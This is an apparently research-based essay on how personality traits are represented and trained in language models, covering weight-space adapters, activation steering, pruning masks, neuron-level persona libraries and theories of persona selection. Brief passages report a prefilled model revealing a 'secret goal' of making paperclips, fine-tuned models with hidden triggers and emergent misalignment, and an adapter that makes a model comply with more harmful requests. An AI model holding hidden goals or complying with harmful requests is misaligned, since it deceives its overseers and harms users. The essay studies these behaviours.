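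which is how quickly the reply becomes more probable as the weights $\theta$ start to move in an adapter's direction, $u$. They scored 40 preference pairs from each trait against all 134 adapters. Each trait's data gave its own adapter the highest score, in 134 cases out of 134. They then used the scores to pick training data for three target directions, and each new adapter moved more toward its own target than toward the other two. That trial was tiny, with 16 training steps on eight prompts, but the method might one day warn a developer that a batch of harmless-looking data will push a model toward a particular trait.

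### The same arrangement without any training

Activations give better evidence about what the model had before training. The project gave the unmodified Qwen3.5-4B each trait's constitution as a system prompt, averaged its activations over the replies to 64 questions, and subtracted the average without the system prompt. The arrangement of these 134 shifts resembled that of the 134 weight changes, with a correlation of 0.70.

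Training moved the activations about as far as prompting did, and in a related direction. The cosine similarity between the two shifts was 0.60 for the same trait and 0.34 for different traits. Since 0.34 is still well above zero, adopting any character probably changes the activations in some way that doesn't depend on which character it is.

An adapter alone moves the activations 0.70 times as far along a trait's direction as a prompt alone does, and the two together move them 1.18 times as far. If the two mechanisms were unrelated, their effects might have added up to 1.70. An adapter seems to put the model in much the same state as an instruction does, though the similarity is probably somewhat inflated because the project used the same constitutions and the same pool of prompts for both.

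It is less clear how well the map predicts behaviour. In the draft's test of 72 evenly spread directions, the angle between two directions correlated at 0.65 with the difference between the judge's scores for them. But only two of the project's four preregistered predictions about the adapters for "sycophantic", "obsequious", "power-seeking" and "corrigible" came true. The companion site, *Personality in weight space*, describes the project's claims about behaviour as its weakest.

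Some directions in the weights do not correspond to a personality that a reader could recognise, and the largest gap on the map is an example. The researchers first thought it was a disposition that English has no word for. They then trained adapters for three words that might fit ("cavalier", "blasé" and "insouciant"), but all three landed further from the gap than existing adapters did. Steering the model into the gap changed its behaviour no more predictably than steering it in a random direction.

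### What the introspection stage adds

The project kept the two stages of character training in separate adapters, so it could examine the second stage alone. All 134 second-stage adapters share one direction, and each has a cosine of about 0.39 with it. The square of the cosine is the share of a weight change's squared length that lies along that direction, here $0.39^2$, or about 15%. The first-stage adapters also have a common direction, but its share is only 8% and varies far more between traits.

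When the researchers added the second stage's common direction to the original model, a reply that had begun "Here are a few options for the message" became "I feel a sharp tug in my chest right now". The share of answers given in the first person by some character rose from zero to 46%. Mixing the same adapters with balanced plus and minus signs, which cancels the common direction, had no such effect.

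Introspection thus seems to give every persona the same habit of talking about itself instead of advising the user. It also makes opposite traits more alike. Adapters for opposite adjectives had a cosine of +0.12 in the second stage, compared with −0.08 in the first. The common direction alone would give any two adapters a cosine of 0.15, so hardly any opposition is left. Preference training can contrast "organised" with "disorganised" because each example contains both kinds of reply, whereas in introspection the organised and disorganised students both write diary entries.

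The merged personas keep the arrangement from the first stage almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.99, and they express most traits more strongly than the first stage alone. This may help explain why the characters that Maiya and colleagues trained held up better after introspection. Perhaps the second stage adds little to the content of a character and mostly teaches the model to speak as one, which would help a poetic assistant and a sarcastic one equally. One planned experiment adds only the common direction to the first-stage adapters and compares the results with the full personas. Another runs the second stage without any trait, because training on any self-written text might produce the same direction.

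The researchers put 15 traits through both stages again from a second random start. Second-stage adapters from different starts were 4.6 times as similar as the overlap of random patterns would predict, an anomaly the researchers can't yet explain. Comparisons of second-stage weights are generally less dependable because the $A$ matrices move more in this stage, by about 10% of their length compared with 1.5% in the first.

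### Finding a personality by deleting weights

Other researchers have tried to show that personalities are in the model before anyone trains them in. In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) did no training and changed the weights only by setting some of them to zero. They used a small set of example replies in the intended character to help choose which ones.

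The researchers ran the examples through the model and measured the average strength of each input to a weight matrix. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the average strength of its input. For each output of the matrix, they kept the highest-scoring weights and deleted the rest, often 60% of the total. Suppose an output depends on two weights, 0.5 and 0.2, and only one can be kept. In introverted text their inputs average 1 and 4, so the scores are 0.5 and 0.8 and the second weight is kept. In extraverted text the inputs average 1 and 2, so the scores are 0.5 and 0.4 and the first is kept. A refined version of the method looks for the weights whose inputs differ most between two opposite characters.

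Ye and colleagues tested this on the Myers–Briggs types, which sort people into 16 groups by four either-or choices, such as introvert or extravert. The best setting on Llama 2 13B produced the intended type in 75% of cases. Most failures produced a neighbouring type, and two types that the method couldn't separate had almost identical activations near the top of the network, with a cosine similarity of 0.99.

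They also used questions about three AI behaviours to compare masks with prompts and supervised fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3 8B, with the best mask for each behaviour.

| Method | Power-seeking | Wealth-seeking | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 45.5% | 47.5% | 63.5% |
| Best mask | 60.5% | 69.5% | 96.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.5% | 71.5% | 98.5% |

Masks clearly beat prompts, but fine-tuning beat masks on all three, and did so on Llama 2 13B too. The questions have two possible answers, so 60.5% for power-seeking isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing.

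The word "subnetwork" suggests that an introvert and an extravert occupy different parts of the model. Yet the masks for introversion and extraversion differed in only 1.34% of their entries on average, and the other three pairs of opposites differed in between 0.75% and 1.08%. Two random masks of that density would differ in 48%. Much of the agreement follows from the method, since the size of a weight counts toward every character's score. Still, if the difference between an introvert and an extravert lies in about one weight in a hundred, the two characters must use nearly all of the same machinery. (One per cent of 13 billion weights is 130 million, so the difference isn't small in absolute terms.)

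Ye and colleagues also looked for the weights that determine the personality type. They masked Llama 3 8B so that it acted as an INFP, a type that prefers feeling to thinking and an open-ended life to a planned one, and then restored one matrix at a time. Restoring a matrix in an early layer changed the score for feeling over thinking from 17–3 to 11–9, and the score for open-ended over planned from 15–4 to 6–13. Restoring an attention matrix in the first layer changed little. The masked weights in some matrices therefore affect the type. But deleting most of a layer and then restoring it changes many things besides personality, and only a comparison with equally large random deletions could separate those changes from an effect on personality itself.

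The deletions might also do damage that the tests miss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, warns of unintended effects on fluency, factual recall or reasoning that coarse benchmarks may not show. Masking lowered Llama 3 8B's MMLU score only from 37.8% to 36.2%, but guessing gives 25%, so the unmasked model's score had little room to fall. The closely related Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.4% when Maiya and colleagues tested it.

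The experiment shows that a model can reach a recognisable personality type with no new weights and, according to the researchers, only a few dozen examples. Their gains on a related role-playing test levelled off after 20 to 50 examples. I don't think the experiment quite shows that a finished introvert already existed in the model, because deciding whether to keep each weight also changes the model, and those decisions carry information from the example replies.

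### Pushing one neuron at a time

The *Neuron Persona Library* is a larger and stranger collection of characters, made by changing the activations of Qwen3-8B and leaving its weights alone. Each of the model's 36 layers has 12,288 units, called neurons, that respond to patterns in the text. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a neuron that responds adds one fixed vector to the model's running activations, in proportion to the strength of its response. The library was made by adding or subtracting that vector directly, for one neuron at a time, and asking the model "Who are you?". Doing both for every neuron took 884,736 separate changes.

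Without a push, the model introduced itself as Qwen, made by Alibaba Cloud. With a push, it claimed to be someone or something other than an AI in 34,220 cases, or about 3.9%. For example, it answered "I am a smallpox virus" when neuron 271 of layer 7 was pushed up.

These pushes are far from gentle. If $w$ is a neuron's vector and $r$ is the typical length of the activations in that layer, the library uses

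$$h \leftarrow h \pm \alpha\, r\, \frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

and starts with $\alpha = 1.25$, so the added vector is longer than the activations it joins. If the reply was incoherent, the creators tried again with 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5 and kept the strongest push that gave a coherent one. A neuron whose vector leads to a smallpox virus under these conditions doesn't necessarily have anything to do with viruses in normal use. Random vectors of the same length might also produce personas, and testing a few thousand of them would show how much the neurons matter.

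A Claude Haiku model assigned the labels, and no human has checked them. Under strong pushes, about a third of replies changed when only the grouping of the computations changed, although 536 of 580 clear personas reappeared in a rerun. One answer to one question is also too little to establish a character, since a model that answers as the smallpox virus might still explain tax law just as Qwen normally does.

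Even so, nobody is likely to have trained Qwen to be a smallpox virus. The model must have built that self-description from things it had learned for other reasons. Breen's version of the experiment points the same way. In *Who does Talkie say it is?*, he pushed neurons in a model trained only on text from before 1931, the one from which Baines and colleagues made their 1928 correspondent. It claimed to be an Egyptian sin-cleanser, a water-hen and Rebellion personified. (Breen sampled the neurons selectively, so his library can't show how common such replies are.)

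Neither library involves training, so neither can show whether fine-tuning uses what is already in the model. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in several fine-tuned models with the same neuron before fine-tuning, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. Their models had hidden triggers, emergent misalignment or traits picked up from another model's outputs. None had a personality adapter, but emergent misalignment is closely related to a trained personality.

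### Which character appears when nobody picks one

If a model contains many characters, removing the usual one without naming a replacement should bring out another. *What am I if not an AI* trained two chat models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer about 200 questions on identity without calling themselves AIs. A GPT model scored the answers, with 60% of the reward for avoiding AI self-reference, 20% for being engaging and 20% for being coherent.

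Mistral's persona was a Catholic woman, usually called Maria, who was an American immigrant or a child of immigrants. Llama's persona varied between replies but was always an outdoorsy, working-class American, and in answers about an ordinary day it was consistently a park ranger called Emily. When asked what they were if not human, Mistral's answer was a house cat and Llama's answers were various wild animals. Both models also answered political questions more directly, and their answers moved toward progressive positions on most topics, although the training questions were about identity.

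Nobody had asked for Maria, so the details presumably came from what Mistral had already learned. But the experimenter agrees that the reward's engagement score is part of the reason the later replies read like autobiographies. In a version without that score, the models settled into flat denials and evasive answers. Maria also came from a single training run, so we can't tell whether Mistral would become her again if the training were repeated.

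Another 2026 experiment ran its training 60 times with no target persona and let the model supply its own reward. The runs ended in different characters. If one alternative character lay just beneath the assistant, the runs should have ended in it repeatedly. Chance during training apparently helps decide which character a model ends up with, which fits a large stock of possible characters better than one hidden self. The 134 adapters, by contrast, kept falling into the same arrangement because their preference data gave each adapter a definite target.

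### Separate dials, shared structure or selection

There are three possible explanations of how traits are stored, and each predicts something different. Each trait might have its own mechanism, so that changing one leaves the others alone. Traits might instead overlap because they share mechanisms. Or the model might store whole characters, and training mainly makes one of them more likely to appear.

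The idea of separate dials is appealing partly because of claims that trait directions are orthogonal (perpendicular). Some of the evidence for this comes from a model with only half a billion weights, which is small even for this research. Directions can also be nearly perpendicular by chance. Two random directions in the 4,096-dimensional output of a Llama 3.1 8B layer have a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016, so a low cosine may only mean that nobody has found a connection. Perpendicular directions can still have entangled effects, as the attempts to add traits together showed.

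In the 134-adapter project, every direction that suppressed a trait also lowered both conscientiousness and intellect. If traits were stored separately, making a model colder should not also make it less organised and less imaginative. Perhaps this happens because all of these directions lead away from the competent assistant. Activation research has also found a single direction for preference that works across six personas. If that holds more widely, kind and cruel characters represent their preferences in the same way, even though the preferences differ, as shared machinery would produce.

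*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* sorts 53 traits into natural, steerable and intractable ones. The intractable traits are evidence against the idea that traits are stored like a set of identical dials, each as easy to turn as the others. If training selects among existing characters, intractable traits could be those that no readily available character has, or those that post-training has made hardest to reach.

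The best evidence for selection is that trained and prompted activations agree, because a prompt can only call up what is already in the model. The small size of a rank-1 adapter is also consistent with selection, since choosing a character should take less information than building one. But traits mostly rise gradually as an adapter's scale increases, whereas the simplest form of selection predicts a jump from one character to another. A model can also be slightly more extraverted without becoming a particular character.

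I think the evidence favours a combination of shared structure and selection. In pretraining, the model learns how people differ from each other and stores those differences in overlapping form across many matrices. Personality training then shifts the model towards a different character it could already play, and also leaves some effects of the training procedure itself. Adapters can approximately turn a trait up or down because small shifts have roughly proportional effects, even though no trait has its own mechanism.

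A good test of this view would be to invent a trait that no one in the training text has, such as becoming more formal whenever the user mentions an even number, and train it in with the usual method. If personality training mostly selects from traits the model already has, the invented trait should need more examples than sarcasm does, and it should lose more when researchers cut its adapter down to rank 1.

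## What a personality label does and does not tell you

An adapter's name describes the personality its makers were aiming for. A reader who knows only the name may expect the wrong behaviour from the model, for several reasons.

### Labels that bundle several dispositions

In everyday speech, an agreeable person is pleasant and easy to get along with. In *Persona Cartography*, Baines and colleagues trained Llama on a definition that combines compliance with concern for others, so nobody could have predicted from the everyday word that lowering agreeableness would make the model help with harmful requests more often. Another group could train a model on compliance alone, also call the trait "agreeableness", and find that lowering it makes the model help with harmful requests less often.

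Their version of low conscientiousness also combines several traits. The general definition describes someone flexible and spontaneous who lives in the present, but one of the narrower statements describes an assistant that is unprepared, ineffective and full of self-doubt. Many spontaneous people are sure of themselves, and self-doubt is closer to neuroticism. If the conscientiousness suppressor makes a model sound anxious, that may be because the constitution includes self-doubt. Training a separate adapter on each part of the definition would show which part causes which effect.

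### What the teacher takes the word to mean

The student learns from the teacher's replies, so it picks up whatever the teacher associates with the label. For some labels, those associations probably come from fiction. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and started its reasoning for it with an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories and essays about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that post-training had rewarded this goal. A teacher told to play a misaligned assistant may well draw on the same material. A student trained on its replies would then resemble a familiar villain, and would be a poor guide to how a model might go wrong by accident.

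### A shortcut in place of a trait

A label can also become attached to a single fixed response. In *THEATRON* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), language models traded one share at a time, Apple or Tesla, over 102 trading days. Each day the model received the price, the news, passages from company filings and the result of its previous decision, then chose to buy, hold or sell. Buying was a bet that the price would rise by the next trading day, selling a bet that it would fall, and holding no bet. Most of the experiments gave the models a persona in the prompt, but the researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to act out three personas, one of them loss-averse.

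In economics, loss aversion means that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Suppose a trader feels losses twice as strongly, and expects the price to move by 1% in one direction or the other. If $p$ is the probability of a rise, buying is worthwhile when

$$p - 2(1-p) > 0,$$

or when $p$ is above two-thirds. The trader should therefore hold on uncertain days and bet on days when the evidence is strong.

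GPT-4.1-mini produced the training labels by judging what each persona would do given the mood of the news and the recent price movement. For loss aversion, it chose hold 813 times, buy 3 times and sell never. A model that ignored the news and always held would match 99.6% of those labels, and the fine-tuned Qwen held every time. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the lopsided labels. Across the three personas, GPT-4.1-mini's labels also differed from those of a fixed rule in 32% of cases, so the labels depended heavily on how this one model interpreted each persona.

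The training hardly changed what the model did. With no persona, Qwen3-8B had already held on 96.5% of days for Apple and 93.9% for Tesla. Describing loss aversion in the prompt had a much larger effect, at least for Tesla, where the model departed from its usual choice on more than 80% of days. Its average return on Tesla was 9.3%, and selling every day would have earned 9.05%, so it was probably selling most of the time. The same model thus never bet when researchers trained the loss-averse label in, but apparently bet against the share almost daily when they put the label in the prompt. In a later period, the larger Qwen3-14B, also prompted to be loss-averse, sold Apple on 77% of days while the share rose by 30.5%.

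Consistency alone wouldn't reveal the problem, because a model that always holds is perfectly consistent. Wang and colleagues therefore also require a persona's decisions to differ from those of other personas and of the model without a persona, to respond to circumstances, and to lean in the direction the label implies. Gemini 2.5 Flash shows why the response to circumstances matters. When prompted to be overconfident, it bought Tesla on all 102 days in all five runs. When prompted to follow the herd in the later Apple period, it also made the same sequence of decisions in all five runs, but those decisions followed the price up and down.

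To test for loss aversion, the researchers checked whether the prompted models held more often after a loss than after a gain, compared with the same models without a persona. The difference was in the expected direction in only two of eight cases, and none of the results was statistically significant. The researchers couldn't run this test on the fine-tuned model because it never bet, so it had no losses or gains to react to.

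This was one training run on a task with three possible actions. Character training uses replies to hundreds of varied messages, so a single repeated response can't fit them as well. But a model could still learn smaller shortcuts. For example, an assistant trained to be remorseful might open every reply with an apology and otherwise be unchanged.

### Looking for traits without starting from human ones

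Even a carefully defined label may divide behaviour in the wrong places. The Big Five came out of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few hidden factors behind the answers to many questions. For example, people who say they enjoy parties also tend to say they talk a lot, so both answers may be modelled as depending on one factor. The strength of a question's link to a factor is called its loading. If two questions have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on the same factor, and share nothing else, their answers should have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Researchers look for loadings that reproduce all the correlations at once with only a few factors. They then read the questions with the highest loadings on each factor and choose a name for it.

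Factor analysis doesn't give a unique set of factors, because the factors can be rotated without changing how well they fit the data. Researchers usually choose a rotation in which each question depends mainly on one factor, because such factors are easier to name.

Baines and colleagues applied this method to Llama 3.1 8B's own behaviour. They generated 2,500 conversations of 15 turns, in which a simulated user played one of 25 character types in one of 100 scenarios. To the end of each conversation they attached 72 questions, one at a time, each with two possible answers. From these 180,000 answers they extracted four factors:

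- tone
- initiative
- didacticism, or roughly how much the model lectures
- epistemic caution, or roughly how careful it is about what it claims to know

None of these is an obvious match for neuroticism or conscientiousness. But the comparison with human traits is indirect, because human factor analysis normally compares different people, whereas this one compared different conversations with a single model. Initiative may vary because some users are vague and others decisive, which would make it more a response to the situation than a lasting trait. Running the same scripts on many differently trained models would come closer to the human case. The list of questions also limits which factors can appear, so there can be no factor for apologising if no question concerns it.

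The evidence that the factors are reliable is mixed. Within Llama, they had values of Cronbach's alpha between 0.72 and 0.87. This statistic rises with the number of questions, $k$, and their average correlation, $\bar r$:

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

The alpha values are respectable, but weakly related questions could produce them. If each factor had 18 questions, an average correlation of only 0.15 between questions would give an alpha of 0.76. The factors reappeared only partially, both in other models and when Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questionnaire.

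The researchers then trained an amplifier and a suppressor for initiative, the factor that explained the most variation. The amplifier worked, but the suppressor was weaker and less specific. Both adapters also lowered epistemic caution. Since they were trained to have opposite effects, the training procedure itself may have caused this shared side effect. A trait discovered in a model's behaviour can therefore serve as a training target, but in this first attempt it wasn't a cleaner target than the human traits.

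The 134-adapter project trained on adjectives that describe human personality, then checked whether the weight changes would group into the Big Five on their own. The analysis treated each adapter like a question on a personality questionnaire and used cosine similarities in place of correlations. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* compares the resulting factors with the human ones using a congruence score, which is calculated like a cosine. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0.85 is the usual minimum for a fair match.

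| Factor found in the weights | Closest Big Five factor | Congruence |
|---|---|---|
| Imagination | Intellect (openness) | 0.68 |
| Warmth | Agreeableness | 0.66 |
| Competence | Conscientiousness | 0.57 |
| Arousal | Extraversion | 0.54 |
| Fearful withdrawal | Emotional stability | 0.41 |

None of the five reaches 0.85. According to the project, its last two factors are rotated relative to the human ones, so fearful withdrawal also resembles extraversion (0.34) and arousal also resembles emotional stability (−0.35). Rotating them back wouldn't bring either up to 0.85. If the two human factors share no adjectives, fearful withdrawal could score at most $\sqrt{0.41^2+0.34^2}$, or about 0.53, against any mixture of them, and arousal could score at most 0.64.

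Noise probably doesn't explain the low scores. When the project matched its deliberately mislabelled adapters to their true training data, it recovered the same five factors, with congruences of 0.98 to 1.00. The number of factors is less certain. According to *Weight-space geometry*, the standard test for how many to keep gave nine, though a more conservative version gave five. The project also extracted five because that was its hypothesis. *The exact Gram, the factor analysis, and the controls*, a methods page from the same project, adds that the five factors are nearly independent, with no correlation above 0.28.

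These results are provisional and concern one small model. They also can't show whether it is Qwen or GLM, which wrote the replies, that organises traits differently from people. *PERSONA* reports almost perpendicular directions for the Big Five, but this doesn't show that those traits are the main ways in which models vary, because other sets of directions could be perpendicular too. For now, "neuroticism" seems to be a usable instruction for training a model, but there is little evidence that it names one of those main ways.

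### Three accounts of what a trained persona is

Researchers also disagree about what the label describes. In Anthropic's persona selection model, it describes a character that the language model learned in pretraining and post-training then selected and refined. Marks and colleagues freely attribute beliefs and goals to the default character, which they call the Assistant, as a reader would to someone in a novel, but not to the network as a whole. To predict the effect of training on a response *y* to an input *x*, they ask, "What sort of character would say *y* in response to *x*?"

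Several things might lie behind the character. The underlying model might have aims of its own and use the Assistant as a mask, or it might be neutral, like a simulation engine. Between these two possibilities, post-training might create a simple mechanism for choosing characters. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged could learn to switch to whichever persona held a user's attention, even if no single persona aimed to keep users engaged.

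Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds gave the role-play account in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They distinguish the simulator, which is the base model together with the process that picks each next word, from the simulacra, the characters it produces. They consider it a mistake to ascribe beliefs or preferences to the dialogue agent. A character can appear to have them, to the extent that the model plays the part convincingly, but there is no true self underneath, only "role-play all the way down". In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan recalls that this framing is attractive in practice because it lets people use human terms for a model's behaviour with fewer risks.

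In both the selection and role-play accounts, the model produces characters, and Marks and colleagues name the 2023 role-play paper among their predecessors. The persona selection model adds a prediction about how training chooses between characters, while the role-play account is mainly about which descriptions are appropriate. Experiments on adapters therefore do little to distinguish the two accounts. The distinction may also matter less in practice, because a model that plays a vengeful character and has access to email can do the same damage as a vengeful agent. Shanahan and colleagues concede that in such cases the distinction starts to look moot.

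On the sceptical account, a trained persona is a collection of response habits, and human personality tests are invalid for it. Its supporters make different claims. Meyer and colleagues argue that yes-saying produces most of the apparent differences between models' questionnaire profiles. That is a claim about the tests, and it leaves open what the models are like. On a stronger version, which Marks and colleagues describe as a rival to their own view, assistants are shallow systems that match a user's input to patterns in their training data. The trader that always held would be a good example of such a system.

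### Findings that would tell them apart

If training selects a character rather than teaching habits, its effects should spread beyond situations that resemble the training data to whatever else that character would do. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds also began to state that the United States has 38 states. That claim doesn't resemble the training data, but a nineteenth-century author might make it and also use the archaic bird names.

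*Story Imprinting* (2026) is an even more direct test, because it trained models only on third-person stories about human characters. The models' assistants took on traits from the characters they resembled. The stories contained no assistant replies, so the models can't have copied a way of answering from them.

Another of Marks and colleagues' examples is weaker. Training on insecure code doesn't make a model broadly malicious if the user's message in each example asks for insecure code. They explain that obeying such a request isn't a sign of bad character. But the model might only be learning a habit of writing insecure code when asked, which would produce the same result.

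Several studies have looked for personas before post-training, when the selection account says they should already exist. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted trait directions early in pretraining and found that they still steered the finished chat model. It concludes that post-training only adjusts how strongly a persona set by pretraining is expressed. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because a direction can still work after later training has changed much of what it acts on. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that base models encoded emotion as detectably as chat models did, and takes this as support for the persona selection model. But recognising fear in a passage is part of reading it, and doesn't show that the assistant's own manner has the same source.

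Changing the pretraining data is a better test. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) built a desired persona into the data from the start. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of its intended values, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training tied the assistant to that persona. Post-training would produce this pattern if it selects among characters the model has already learned, since a model can learn a character without responding as that character.

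Other findings fit the selection account less well. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out the sum correctly, answered "No", and then corrected itself. This looks like a habit of answering "No" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model tried to portray one character from contradictory information and did so badly. That may be right, but if every lapse can be explained as a bad portrayal, hardly any behaviour could be evidence against the account.

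Another difficulty is that the Assistant's preferences can affect words that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. In a coin-flip experiment, the researchers wrote a user's message offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 a pleasant task for heads and a harmful one for tails, and stopped just before the result. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while its base model was close to even.

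Anyone with a sarcastic adapter could easily run a similar test by having the model write the user's next message, a news report and a recipe, with no assistant in any of them. If only the assistant's replies are sarcastic, training has changed a character. If the recipe is sarcastic too, training has changed how the model writes in general, and calling that a "personality" is misleading.

Human trait concepts can be measurable in a model even when one human questionnaire fails to measure them. In the 134-adapter project, a model's tendency to agree with statements correlated at 0.72 with its neuroticism score on the Big Five Inventory, which makes that score nearly useless. But TRAIT, in which the model chooses between responses to 1,600 described situations, separated adapters for the high end of each of the five factors from those for the low end. Its agreeableness score correlated at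 0.82 with an adapter's position on the warmth factor in the weights.

The same explanation may not fit every trained persona. The loss-averse trader looks like a habit, while the assistants that absorbed traits from stories look like selected characters. A label such as "loss-averse" or "loving" could describe either a habit or a selected character.

### Restating a label as a claim that could be false

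The remedy is to replace the label with a statement about behaviour that a test could contradict. This requires defining the target and choosing an instrument to measure it, the scale of the adapter, a comparison and the conditions. The table does this for an adapter trained on low agreeableness in Llama 3.1 8B, using illustrative numbers.

| What to specify | Choice for the low-agreeableness adapter |
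|---|---|
| Target definition | Gives way less often when a user objects. Concern for other people's welfare gets a separate claim. |
| Instrument | 400 factual questions, each with a correct answer from the model and a mistaken objection from the user. Human raters count how often the model withdraws its answer. |
| Scale | 1.0, with 0.5 and 1.5 added to see whether the effect grows |
| Comparison | A control adapter made by the same procedure, and the original model |
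| Conditions | English, no system prompt, questions absent from the training data, objections in the second turn and again in the fifteenth |

The claim then reads: at a scale of 1.0 and under these conditions, Llama withdraws correct answers at least ten percentage points less often with the low-agreeableness adapter than with the control adapter. If the rates are 30% and 40%, the standard error of the difference is

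$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7}{400}+\frac{0.4\times0.6}{400}}\approx 0.034,$$

or 3.4 points, so 400 questions are enough to distinguish a ten-point difference from no difference. They aren't enough to show that the true difference is at least ten points, which would take a larger observed gap or more questions.

A model that never withdraws an answer would also pass this test, so the researchers need a second set of questions in which the model's answer is wrong and the user's objection is right. With the adapter, the model should still correct most of those mistakes. If it doesn't, training has taught it to keep its answers whatever the user says.

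The claim about concern for others needs a separate test, such as a set of harmful requests mixed with harmless ones that sound similar. *Persona Cartography* suggests that the adapter would make the model comply with more of the harmful requests than the control does. The results may support only one of the two claims. If the model gives way less often but doesn't comply with more harmful requests, "stubborn" is a better name for the adapter than "disagreeable". If it complies with more harmful requests but gives way as readily as before, "callous" would be closer.
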